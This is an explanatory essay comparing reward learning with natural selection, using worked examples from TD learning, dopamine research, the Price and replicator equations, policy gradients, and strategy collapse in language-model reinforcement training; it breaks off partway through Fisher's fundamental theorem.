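# How reward signals in learning systems relate to evolutionary fitness

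## What reward, fitness and selection mean

Reward signals and evolutionary fitness both help explain how behaviour comes to suit its surroundings. A reward signal changes what one animal or machine does during its life, while differences in fitness change the makeup of a population over many generations. A laboratory mouse is subject to both. A tone sounds in its cage, and a second later a drop of sugar water appears at a spout. The mouse ignores the tone at first, but after a few days it runs to the spout as soon as the tone begins. If the experimenter stops delivering sugar, the mouse gradually stops running to the spout.

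Two different questions connect this mouse with evolution. The historical question is whether evolution made sugar rewarding because mice that sought it out left more descendants. The question about learning is whether reward picks among the mouse's behaviours in the way that fitness picks among mice, and it would arise even for a computer program with no ancestors. Answering yes to one does not settle the other. Evolution could have produced a reward system that works nothing like selection, and an engineer can write a learning rule that works much like selection but uses a reward unrelated to reproduction.

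### The conditions for natural selection

The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the best-known short statement of natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970), where he reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions. Individuals in a population vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and inheritance makes parents and offspring correlated in how much each contributes to future generations. The population changes as long as all three conditions hold.

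Lewontin concluded that anything with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve. These conditions require neither genes nor scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster. One of Lewontin's examples was a test tube containing RNA and the enzyme that copies it. A chemical inhibitor increased the doubling time of the ordinary RNA to 4.1 minutes but that of a mutant to only 2.0, so the mutant outgrows the original when the inhibitor is present. He also discussed Macfarlane Burnet's theory of immunity, in which the body has a great variety of cells, each making one antibody, and an invading substance stimulates the matching cells to multiply. If cells can undergo selection inside a single animal during its lifetime, it is at least not absurd to suggest that behaviours or brain circuits might too.

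The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has looked for counterexamples to these summaries. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), he pointed out that the trait must pass from parent to offspring, but fitness itself need not. Suppose tall animals leave more offspring in one generation and height runs in families. The next generation will be taller, even if height has by then stopped affecting reproduction. Inheritance also doesn't require faithful copying. Offspring need only resemble their parents more than they resemble a random member of the parents' generation.

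Godfrey-Smith also considers a disease that kills animals of type B faster than animals of type A, so that A becomes more common, during a period when no animal reproduces. He thinks the intuitive view that such culling is part of natural selection but not sufficient for it is largely right, though he finds it hard to state a rule that gives this result. The mouse's learning is similar. When the tone sounds, the mouse now runs to the spout instead of wandering about. One behaviour has become more frequent and others less so, but it is not obvious that anything has reproduced. Anyone who wants to call this selection in the full sense has to identify something in the mouse that plays the role of reproduction.

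### Absolute, relative and inclusive fitness

Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism or type to later generations, which can differ from its actual contribution. If an owl catches a healthy young mouse before it breeds, the mouse leaves no pups, but that doesn't mean its fitness was zero. *Redefining Fitness* (2025) describes fitness as "an underlying capacity and its associated probability". Chance can easily outweigh differences in that capacity. J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation which raises the expected number of surviving offspring by a small fraction s has a chance of only about 2s of establishing itself, so a mutation with a one per cent advantage disappears about 98 times in 100.

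Haldane was working with absolute fitness, the expected number of surviving offspring over one life cycle. *Why there are so many definitions of fitness in models* (Smith, Doulcier and colleagues, 2026) explains why population geneticists more often use relative fitness, which tracks a type's share of the next generation. The new share is the old share multiplied by the type's fitness and divided by the population average. Say half of a population of mice finds sugar strongly rewarding, and those mice leave 1.2 surviving offspring each while the others leave 1.0. The average is 1.1, and the sugar-lovers' share goes from 0.5 to 0.5 × 1.2 / 1.1, or about 0.545. If the figures were 0.6 and 0.5, the share would rise by the same amount while the population collapsed, and relative fitness would not show the collapse. Relative fitness is a property of two genotypes compared, whereas a single genotype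 has an absolute fitness by itself (*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*).

Counting offspring per lifetime also ignores how quickly individuals reproduce. In an example from Godfrey-Smith, every individual eventually splits in two, but type A does so faster than type B. Both types have the same number of offspring per lifetime, yet A still takes over. For such cases biologists use a growth rate per unit of time. Smith and colleagues treat this rate as one more way of making fitness measurable, useful for some purposes and not for others.

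W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives. He started with the individual's own production of adult offspring, subtracted the part due to its neighbours' help or harm, and added its effects on its neighbours' reproduction, each weighted by relatedness (one half for a full sibling, one eighth for a cousin). If a mouse gives up one pup so that its sister can raise three more, its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + ½ × 3, or +0.5, so selection favours the sacrifice. The subtraction prevents double counting. If the sister's help in return lets the mouse raise extra pups, those pups count, at half weight, toward the sister's inclusive fitness and not the mouse's.

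Biologists currently disagree about this subtraction. Fromhage and colleagues have argued that it removes too much for inclusive fitness to predict how organisms behave. They want to replace inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the benefits and costs an individual receives from others. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, answer that this misreads Hamilton, whose definition subtracts only the social effects peculiar to one individual's surroundings and keeps those that everyone in the population experiences. They add that folk inclusive fitness alone does not predict the direction of selection. The comparison with reward does not depend on who is right, since both sides count relatives' offspring, which is enough to rule out the common shorthand that an animal's fitness is just the number of its young.

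### Fitness and fitness functions

In evolutionary computing, fitness instead means a score calculated by a rule that the programmer has written, called the fitness function. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions and uses their scores to decide which to copy with random changes and which to discard. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) give the example of a legged robot. The fitness function measures how far each robot walks before it falls over, and the program makes altered copies of the controllers whose robots walked furthest.

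An evolutionary algorithm scores candidates first, then uses the scores to decide which ones to copy. Eiben and Smith's *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* describes fitness in such an algorithm as a "predefined a priori quantity" that drives selection and reproduction, and fitness in nature as an "a posteriori effect of selection and reproduction". The contrast is slightly too neat, because natural fitness is usually defined as expected reproductive success, not a tally taken afterwards. But no mechanism in a wild population computes that expectation and then uses it to allocate matings.

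A horse breeder who mates only the fastest horses is applying a fitness function, speed. As a result, the fast horses leave more foals, which gives them high fitness in the biologist's sense. Lehman and colleagues describe digital systems in which self-copying programs compete for processor time and memory, with no target or explicit fitness function. Some of these programs still leave more copies than others. Differences in fitness can therefore arise wherever things reproduce, with or without a fitness function to score the candidates first.

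The mouse's reward system responds to the sugar, and that response makes the mouse run to the spout more often. Reward looks more like a fitness function than like fitness in that the evaluation comes before the change in behavior.

### Rewards, reward signals and value

The word reward also has more than one meaning. In ordinary speech, and in much of psychology, a reward is an object or event, such as a drop of sugar given to a mouse. In reinforcement learning, the branch of computing that studies learning from reward, it is a number. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, recommend calling that number a reward signal, to distinguish it from the object or event that sets it off. The signal is inside the mouse, and the same drop of sugar can set off a strong signal when the mouse is hungry and a weak one when it has just eaten.

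A reward function is the rule that turns situations into reward signals. In artificial intelligence, an engineer supplies it. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that, for animals, researchers ultimately trace it to evolution across generations. An evolved reward function need not reward reproduction itself, however. Reward of this kind, which is in place before any learning starts, is called primary reward. Standard examples of its triggers in animals are high-calorie food, sex and bodily harm, which triggers negative reward. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) contrasts these with a twenty-dollar bill, which people have to learn to want.

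Like the banknote, the tone in the mouse's cage can't be eaten, but after training it has value, meaning that the mouse has learned to expect reward from that point on. The tone's value depends on the value of whatever usually comes next, which depends on what comes after that, so a reward at the end of a long chain can give value to its beginning. Scores in an evolutionary algorithm are not linked in this way. *AGAR* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to the evolution of computer programs, points out that a child program is a new object, not a later state of its parent, and that no equation links the parent's score to the child's. Ordinary evolutionary search therefore assigns credit by letting candidates survive or not, without working out which earlier step deserved it.

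### One temporal-difference update

The standard account of how value comes to track reward is the temporal-difference update, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. At each step the learner compares what it expected with what it got plus what it now expects:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward signal, V(now) and V(next) are the values of the present state and the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the prediction error. The learner then moves its estimate part of the way towards the new evidence by adding αδ to V(now), where α is a learning rate.

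For the mouse, let the sugar give r = 1, let nothing of interest follow it (so V(next) = 0), and set γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The tone starts with a value of 0. On the first trial the prediction error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the tone rises to 0.5. Three more trials, in the last of which the experimenter withholds the sugar, go like this:

| Trial | Value of tone before | Reward signal | Prediction error | Value of tone after |
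|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no sugar) | 0.875 | 0 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

With training, the prediction error moves from the sugar to the tone. The sugar on trial 3 is the same as on trial 1, but the error it produces is a quarter of the size. The tone comes at unpredictable moments, so the silence before it has a value of about 0. When the tone starts on trial 4, the mouse passes from a state with a value of 0 to one with a value of 0.875. No sugar has arrived yet, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.875 − 0 = 0.875.

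The rule also explains a result in animal learning called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and experimenters then add a sound to the light and follow the pair with food every time, the rat learns nothing about the sound. Pairing the sound with food is evidently not enough for learning. The light already predicts the food in full, so the error is zero and the rat's predictions don't change.

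What the mouse does when it hears the tone depends on its policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions. It might have a 20 per cent chance of running to the spout at first, and a 95 per cent chance later. Prediction errors can train the policy as well as the values, by making an action more probable when a positive error follows it and less probable when a negative one does. This helps when consequences come late. A rat in a maze may take a wrong turn and reach a dead end only many steps later. If each position in the maze has a value, the wrong turn produces a negative error straight away.

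### The dopamine result of 1997

The temporal-difference update began as a model of behaviour. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, connected it with the activity of single neurons. They reviewed recordings from two midbrain regions in alert monkeys, where neurons release dopamine, a chemical messenger. In one task a light came on, the monkey had to touch a lever, and a drop of fruit juice followed. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, they fired the burst at the light instead, and the juice, now fully predicted, produced none. When the juice failed to arrive, firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

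These are the same three patterns as in the mouse example: a positive error when a reward is unexpected, an error that moves to the cue, and a negative error when a predicted reward is omitted. Schultz and colleagues concluded that the neurons' output tracks the difference between the reward received and the reward predicted, rather than simply marking the arrival of something good. On this account, dopamine carries the prediction error and not the reward signal r, which is only one of the terms used to calculate that error.

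The recordings show that the firing matches a formula. The evidence that it also drives learning comes from other findings the paper cites, such as slower learning in animals given drugs that block dopamine receptors. The bursts did not differ between apple and juice, and unpleasant events such as a puff of air to the hand did not trigger them. Schultz and colleagues noted that a creature with only this one general signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, so other brain systems presumably handle the details. Later experiments have challenged parts of the account, but it remains the usual starting point for claims that brains learn by reward.

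### What changes, and how fast

Over one trial, which lasts a second or two for the mouse, the state changes, a reward signal may arrive, and a prediction error slightly adjusts a few values and action probabilities. Over a lifetime, these adjustments add up to a set of values and a policy. Over generations, the frequencies of genetic variants change, which changes the reward function and learning mechanisms that mice are born with.

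Singh and colleagues describe the two longer processes as nested searches. An evolutionary search looks for a good reward function, and within each lifetime a learner looks for good values given that reward function. They expect the two searches to pick up different things. A taste for sugar can be worth building in because sugar contains energy everywhere. But a mouse has to learn for itself that a particular tone predicts sugar, since that is true only in its cage.

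Selection and reinforcement learning both make something more common because of its consequences. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) notes that selection shifts the frequencies of strategies in a population, that reinforcement learning shifts the probabilities of actions in an individual, and that equations of a similar form describe both. The two processes differ much more in what they pass on. The mouse's pups inherit its liking for sugar but have to learn about the tone from scratch. Some engineers have removed that restriction from their own systems by using algorithms that write what a candidate has learned into the code its offspring inherit.

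## Where learning from reward follows the equations of natural selection

Under some learning rules, the probabilities of a learner's actions change by exactly the same equation as the shares of types under natural selection, but under others, including some of the most widely used, the equations are only similar. Telling these cases apart requires two equations from evolutionary theory. The Price equation holds for any population that changes, while the replicator equation requires more assumptions but predicts more.

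### The Price equation

George Price's equation, published in 1970, splits the change in the average value of a trait into a part due to selection and a part due to transmission. In the notation of *Behavioral selection in structured populations*, which applies it to behaviour within a lifetime, it reads:

w̄ Δb̄ = Cov(wᵢ, bᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δbᵢ)

Parent i has a trait value bᵢ, such as its body length, and a fitness wᵢ, which in this equation is its actual number of offspring, not the expected number. Δbᵢ is the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. A bar marks an average over the population, so Δb̄ is the change in the average trait value from one generation to the next. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when parents with a higher b tend to leave more offspring, and E is the average over all parents. The covariance term is the selection part, and the other term is the transmission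 part.

In the previous section's example, half the mice find sugar strongly rewarding and leave 1.2 offspring each, while the others leave 1.0. Let b be 1 for a sugar-lover and 0 for any other mouse. The covariance is the average of w times b, minus the product of their averages: 0.5 × 1.2 − 1.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If pups always inherit the taste, the transmission part is zero, and the average of b rises by 0.05 / 1.1, or about 0.045, the same as before.

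Now suppose one in ten of the sugar-lovers' pups fails to inherit the taste. The transmission part becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.1) = −0.06, which outweighs the 0.05 from selection. The share of sugar-lovers falls to about 0.491 even though they leave more offspring than the others.

The equation doesn't depend on mouse biology. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) derives it from the definition of a change in an average by rearranging the terms.

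### From Price to the replicator equation

Suppose that a population contains several types and that offspring always belong to their parent's type. Pick one type, now calling it i, and let the trait be 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else. The average of this trait is just the type's share of the population, xᵢ, a special case that *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* points out. Faithful copying makes the transmission part zero. The covariance is xᵢwᵢ − xᵢw̄, where wᵢ is now the fitness of type i, so:

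Δxᵢ = xᵢ(wᵢ − w̄) / w̄

This is the replicator equation for separate generations. To get the version for continuous time, let each type multiply by 1 + fᵢdt during a very short time dt, where fᵢ is its growth rate. The average w̄ then approaches 1, and the equation becomes:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

The left side is how fast the type's share changes, and f̄ is the average growth rate, weighted by each type's share. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) summarizes the rule as "Grow what is above average". A type with a share of zero stays at zero, and the shares of two types with equal growth rates stay in the same ratio whatever happens to the other types. If copying is imperfect, the equation needs a term for mutation.

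### A learner that obeys the replicator equation

Consider a learner that faces the same choice again and again, with a fixed list of options. It picks option i with probability pᵢ and receives an average reward rᵢ for it. Many learners store a score for each option, its logit yᵢ, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule, which makes pᵢ proportional to e raised to the power yᵢ. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, an option gains only if its logit rises faster than the average logit:

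dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(dyᵢ/dt − Σⱼ pⱼ dyⱼ/dt)

The sum is the average change in logits, weighted by each option's probability. We still need to find how learning changes the logits.

Policy-gradient methods move them in the direction that most quickly increases the expected reward, r̄ = Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ. A small increase in yᵢ changes r̄ at the rate pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), which is the option's probability times its advantage. Ordinary policy gradient moves each logit by that amount. Natural policy gradient first corrects for the fact that equal changes in logits can produce very unequal changes in probabilities. The correction uses a matrix called the Fisher information, and for a softmax learner its effect is to cancel the factor pᵢ. Each logit then moves by its advantage alone, rᵢ − r̄. The probability-weighted average of the advantages is always zero, so the sum in the equation above disappears:

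dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

This is the replicator equation, with probabilities in place of population shares and reward in place of fitness, measured as a growth rate. An option with a reward of zero therefore does not vanish at once, as a type with zero offspring would, and rewards can be negative. If the learner takes steps of size η instead of changing continuously, each step multiplies an option's probability by e raised to the power ηrᵢ and then rescales the total to 1. That factor corresponds to the number of offspring. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) notes that this procedure, which computer scientists call Hedge or multiplicative weights, is the same as the replicator equation in discrete time.

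### Three options under two gradients

The factor pᵢ can reverse the direction in which an option's probability changes. Suppose a learner chooses among three options with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and their rewards are 0, 0.9 and 4. The mean reward is 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 4 = 0.98.

| Option | Probability | Reward | Advantage | Rate of change, replicator equation | Rate of change, ordinary softmax gradient |
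|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | −0.98 | −0.588 | −0.212 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.9 | −0.08 | −0.016 | +0.044 |
| C | 0.2 | 4 | +3.02 | +0.604 | +0.168 |

Each entry in the replicator column is the option's probability times its advantage. Option B's reward is 0.08 below the mean, so its probability changes at the rate 0.2 × (−0.08) = −0.016.

Under the ordinary gradient, the logits change by those same three products, −0.588, −0.016 and +0.604. Their weighted average is 0.6 × (−0.588) + 0.2 × (−0.016) + 0.2 × 0.604 = −0.235. B's logit falls by only 0.016, much less than the average, so B's probability rises at the rate 0.2 × (−0.016 + 0.235), about 0.044. This happens because A is common and its reward is below the mean, so its logit falls steeply enough to raise the probabilities of both B and C. With the natural gradient, the weighted average of the logit changes is always zero, so an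 option below the mean cannot gain probability this way.

B's gain is temporary. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) prove in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that the ordinary gradient, like the replicator equation, eventually drives the probability of every option with less than the highest reward towards zero. They also find that if two options tie for the highest reward, the ordinary gradient keeps increasing the ratio of the more probable option's probability to the other's, whereas the replicator equation keeps that ratio constant.

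The difference between the two rules affects performance more when the rewards change. Hennes and colleagues had a learner guess whether an opponent would play heads or tails, with the opponent playing heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, the learner rarely chose tails, and under the ordinary gradient that low probability slowed its recovery. When they added a third option that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while Hedge's shortfall stayed constant. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* lists softmax policy gradient as the counterpart of multiplicative weights, but the pairing is therefore exact only for the natural version of the gradient.

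### Cross learning, Q-learning and exploration

Economists reached the replicator equation from a simpler learning rule, which John Cross proposed in 1973. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. After choosing an option and receiving reward r, the learner reduces the probability of every other option by the fraction αr, where α is a small step size, and adds the total removed to the probability of the chosen option. The probability of option i, pᵢ, therefore rises by αrᵢ(1 − pᵢ) when the learner picks i, and falls by αrⱼpᵢ when the learner picks another option j. Averaging over the choices gives an expected change of αpᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward across options, weighted by their probabilities.

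This holds only on average. On a single trial, even the worst option becomes more probable if the learner picks it and gets any reward. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) showed that a learning model of this family converges to the replicator equation in a continuous-time limit, and they note in the working-paper version that the match requires certain conditions. Later researchers extended the link to Q-learning, in which the learner estimates a value for each option and uses these estimates to choose. *Evolutionary game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Tuyls and Nowé, 2005) and *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning* (Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues, 2015) survey this work.

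For a Q-learner that chooses by softmax, the replicator equation acquires an additional term for exploration, as *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) explains. If the learner updates all its options equally often, the equation is:

dpᵢ/dt = αpᵢ[(rᵢ − r̄)/τ − (ln pᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ)]

Here τ is the temperature, which sets how randomly the learner chooses. The second bracket makes common options less frequent and rare ones more frequent, much as mutation does in a population, which prevents the best option from taking over completely. With the three rewards above and a temperature of 1, the learner settles into choosing the options about 1.7, 4.2 and 94.0 per cent of the time. Under the plain replicator equation, the third option would reach 100 per cent.

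Other value learners don't fit even this extended form. An ε-greedy learner picks the option with the highest estimated value, except that with probability ε it picks at random. Its choice probabilities stay fixed as the estimates change, until a different option has the highest estimate, and then they jump. With three options and ε = 0.1, the second-best and the worst each have a 3.3 per cent chance of being chosen, however far apart their rewards are.

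Learners that explore can reach a different outcome from the one the replicator equation predicts. In the donation game, a player who cooperates bears a cost c to give the other player a larger benefit b. Defecting always earns c more than cooperating, so the replicator equation eliminates cooperation. But *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* identifies a state in which ε-greedy learners mostly cooperate because their estimates for the two actions stay equal. This state exists only when the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.5 if the benefit is four times the cost.

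Too little exploration is also a problem for the replicator equation, because a type that is absent can never appear. *Why Learning Doesnt Add Up* excludes starting points with absent types from its analysis for this reason. A softmax learner never assigns an option a probability of exactly zero, but if an option has one chance in a billion, a learner that samples a few thousand times will almost certainly never observe its reward.

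### Delayed rewards and shared weights

When an action is rewarded only after several further steps, its long-run value, rather than its immediate reward, corresponds to fitness. Hennes and colleagues replace r with this value and r̄ with the value of the current state, which gives each state its own replicator equation. An early move's value depends on what the learner will do later, so its "fitness" can rise just because the learner has improved at later moves. The value also depends on γ, the discount factor for future rewards. In a repeated donation game with a benefit four times the cost, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that "win-stay, lose-shift", a well-known cooperative strategy, is stable only if γ exceeds one third.

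Learners can miss some delayed effects of their actions entirely. Leimar and McNamara (2019), in *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias*, simulated individuals who learned over many rounds how much to invest in a joint project. An individual who invests less does better in the long run, because its partners gradually learn to make up part of the shortfall. The learners did not account for this because they responded only to each round's reward. Over generations, natural selection in the same simulated population produced individuals who overestimated the cost of investing and so learned to invest less. The bias was largest in pairs, and individuals who invested alone evolved none on average. Selection and learning can thus favour different behaviour in the same game, even when the rewards initially measure fitness accurately.

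The derivation also assumed that the learner can adjust each logit separately. In a neural network, every logit depends on the same weights, so a change that makes one answer more likely alters the others. Neural Replicator Dynamics, an algorithm by Hennes and colleagues, passes each advantage to the logits without the factor pᵢ. It adapted faster than the ordinary gradient in three card games whose rewards the experimenters repeatedly reversed. But it still uses the ordinary gradient to turn changes in the logits into changes in the weights, so with a network it only partly follows the replicator equation.

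Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, give a way to measure this interference. For each possible solution to a problem, there is a direction in which to shift a language model's weights to make that solution more likely. Training on solution j changes the log-probability of solution i by roughly the learning rate times j's advantage times the overlap (the dot product) of their two directions. A poor solution can therefore become more likely because it resembles a good one. This is loosely similar to genetic linkage, where a useless variant spreads because it sits close to a useful one on a chromosome. On a set of mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues found much stronger positive overlap between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different ones, so training seems to raise or lower the probability of whole methods more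 than of individual answers.

### Strategy collapse in language models

Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) to train language models to reason. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a checker gives each one a reward. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines an answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Subtracting the mean is the step that resembles the replicator equation.

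Barzdukas and colleagues made this kind of selection easy to observe by training a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer about half the time as "Alice" and half the time as "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and Bob did the reverse. They then rewarded only correct answers to A questions, and the model came to answer as Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on A questions and fell from 40 per cent to zero on B questions, although the questions under the two labels were identical. Reinforcement had mostly changed how often the model used each policy, with little change to the policies themselves. However, the researchers had trained these two policies into the model, and an ordinary model may not contain such distinct policies.

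In ordinary models, selection shows up as a loss of variety. *DyJR* (2026) counted the distinct solution strategies in 16 derivations for each of 50 mathematics problems. The base model used at least two strategies on 78 per cent of the problems before GRPO training and on 12 per cent after it. With a replay method designed to preserve diversity, the figure was 58 per cent. Huang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the learning rate and the length of answers, that GRPO and two related methods tend to concentrate nearly all the probability for a problem on one strategy while maintaining accuracy. They argue that a model cannot stay accurate across many problems with so few strategies, which would explain why accuracy in their training runs eventually dropped abruptly.

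The replicator equation predicts such a concentration when one strategy succeeds more often than the others, but it does not predict that one of two equally successful strategies will disappear. The ordinary softmax gradient widens any early lead one of them has over the other, and luck in sampling could have the same effect, much as chance eliminates genetic variants in small populations. Counting the surviving strategies can't distinguish between these explanations, so the collapse is weaker evidence for replicator dynamics than it first appears.

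The closest match is in models that train without being given the correct answers. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. The probability of answer i, pᵢ, is therefore both its share of the model's answers and its fitness. If three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the mean reward is 0.44, and the leading answer has an advantage of 0.16 over that mean whether or not it is correct.

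Hwang and Hwang then add a pull towards equal probabilities. Under natural policy gradient, learning then follows a known equation from evolutionary theory for selection with uniform mutation. With ten possible answers, one answer always comes to dominate if the pull's strength is below 0.1, and all answers end up equally likely if it is above about 0.28. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting probabilities. The thresholds are the same for the ordinary gradient, which changes the path of learning but not its stable end points. The pull preserves the order of the answers by probability, so it can stop a less likely correct answer from disappearing but can't make it the most likely. When Hwang and Hwang gave a real model a bonus for rare answers, it was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in 32 attempts but less likely to be right on a single attempt.

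Their theory treats one problem at a time. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) studies a more drastic collapse, in which the model often ends up giving the same answer to every problem, and reports that this happens only when training covers many problems. In experiments with a small network, Ding prevented the collapse by removing the direction of change that the problems shared, and brought it back by restoring that direction. A separate replicator equation for each problem would not capture this shared effect.

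### What a shared equation can show

Frank's paper takes the comparison well beyond policy gradients. Starting from the Price equation, he derives a general form for a step of learning or selection:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

Here θ is a list of traits or network weights, f is the slope of performance with respect to each of them, and M is a matrix that rescales the slopes. b covers other directed changes, such as momentum from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M contains the variances and covariances of the traits, because a trait that doesn't vary can't respond to selection. In Newton's method, a standard way to find a maximum, M comes from the curvature of the function. Frank fits Bayesian updating and the common algorithms for training neural networks into the same form.

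This is a good way to locate differences. In the three-option example, both learners get the same f from the rewards. For the natural gradient, M is the covariance matrix of the options, exactly as in selection among types, while the ordinary gradient applies that matrix twice. But Frank describes the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, similarly values the Price equation mainly as a general theory of selection rather than as a way to predict evolution.

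The Price equation fits any process of change. Learning would therefore fit it whether or not it works like natural selection, so the fit is not evidence of a common mechanism. For example, waves that carry the small pebbles off a beach raise the average size of those that remain. With w set to 1 for pebbles that stay and 0 for those that go, the equation describes this change perfectly, although pebbles neither breed nor learn. *A generalized Price equation for fuzzy set-mappings* (Borgstede, 2025) extends the equation to cultural change, learning from consequences and physical systems.

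A fit to the replicator equation is better evidence because some learners don't fit it, including the ordinary softmax gradient and the ε-greedy learner. In *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism*, Farzulla (2026) distinguishes in this way between identities, which follow from definitions, and results about dynamics, which need conditions that may not hold. He also warns that a type can stay common because it reproduces quickly, because it survives well or because some other process keeps recreating it, and that calling all of these fitness after seeing what survived is circular.

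Even when the equations match exactly, they describe only how the shares change. Leimar and McNamara note that their learning rule resembles the Price equation, but still call selection and learning "fundamentally different processes". In *Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents*, Jung, Asnacios and colleagues (2026) model a swarm of simple robots that copy each other's policies. When two robots meet, one overwrites its policy with the other's, and the robot with the higher reward is more likely to be copied. An observer could therefore trace each policy's descent from robot to robot. A single learner using natural policy gradient can follow the same equation by adjusting a few numbers, without any copying.

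## Whether selection and reward learning maximise anything

Under the replicator equation, whatever is above average becomes more common, but only special conditions make the average keep rising until it can rise no further. People who say that selection maximises fitness, or that learning maximises reward, may also mean different things. Some mean that the process tends to raise the quantity, and others mean that it comes to rest where the quantity is highest. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a process that always raises the quantity may still stop at a local peak below the highest one. Biologists who study behaviour usually mean that animals end up looking as if designed to maximise their own fitness. The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017), in *Fitness Maximization*, sorts such claims into four kinds and argues that none entails another.

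### A game in which selection lowers the average

In the donation game discussed earlier, cooperating gives the partner a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1 to the cooperator, and every player has a baseline payoff of 2. If players meet at random and a share x of them cooperates, a defector gets 2 + 3x on average, a cooperator gets 1 + 3x, and the mean payoff is 2 + 2x. If payoffs are growth rates and offspring behave as their parents did, cooperators' growth rate is always 1 lower than defectors', so their share falls at the rate x(1 − x).

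| Share of cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.7 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| 0% | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The mean falls from 3.8 to 2, the lowest value possible for any mixture of the two types. Selection alone causes this fall, without mutation, chance or any change in the rules of the game.

Two reward learners can follow the same path as the share of cooperators did. A learner that cooperates with probability p, and whose partner cooperates with probability q, expects a reward of 2 + 3q − p. It can always gain by lowering p, and it has no control over q. If both start at 0.9 and learn by natural policy gradient, each one's probability of cooperating falls at the same rate as that share, p(1 − p), and its expected reward falls from 3.8 to 2. At the start, a learner's own adjustment raises its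 reward at a rate of 0.09, while its partner's identical adjustment lowers it at a rate of 0.27.

Other kinds of learner can reach the same outcome. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* finds that when the game has a single round, mutual defection is the only outcome in which each learner's preferred action is its best reply to the other's. The cooperative state of ε-greedy learners described earlier persists only because they explore too little to discover that defecting earns a higher reward. Repeating the game can change the result, because "win-stay, lose-shift" can then be stable. With these payoffs, that stability requires a discount factor above one half.

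### Fisher's fundamental theorem

The donation game seems to contradict the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. The theorem equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics. Because a variance can't be negative, many readers took him to have proved that mean fitness never falls.

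For types that breed true, a little algebra resolves the contradiction. Mean fitness is the sum of each type's share times its fitness, so it can change because the shares change or because the fitnesses themselves do. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* shows that the part due to changing shares equals the variance in fitness:

df̄/dt = Var(f) + Σᵢ xᵢ dfᵢ/dt

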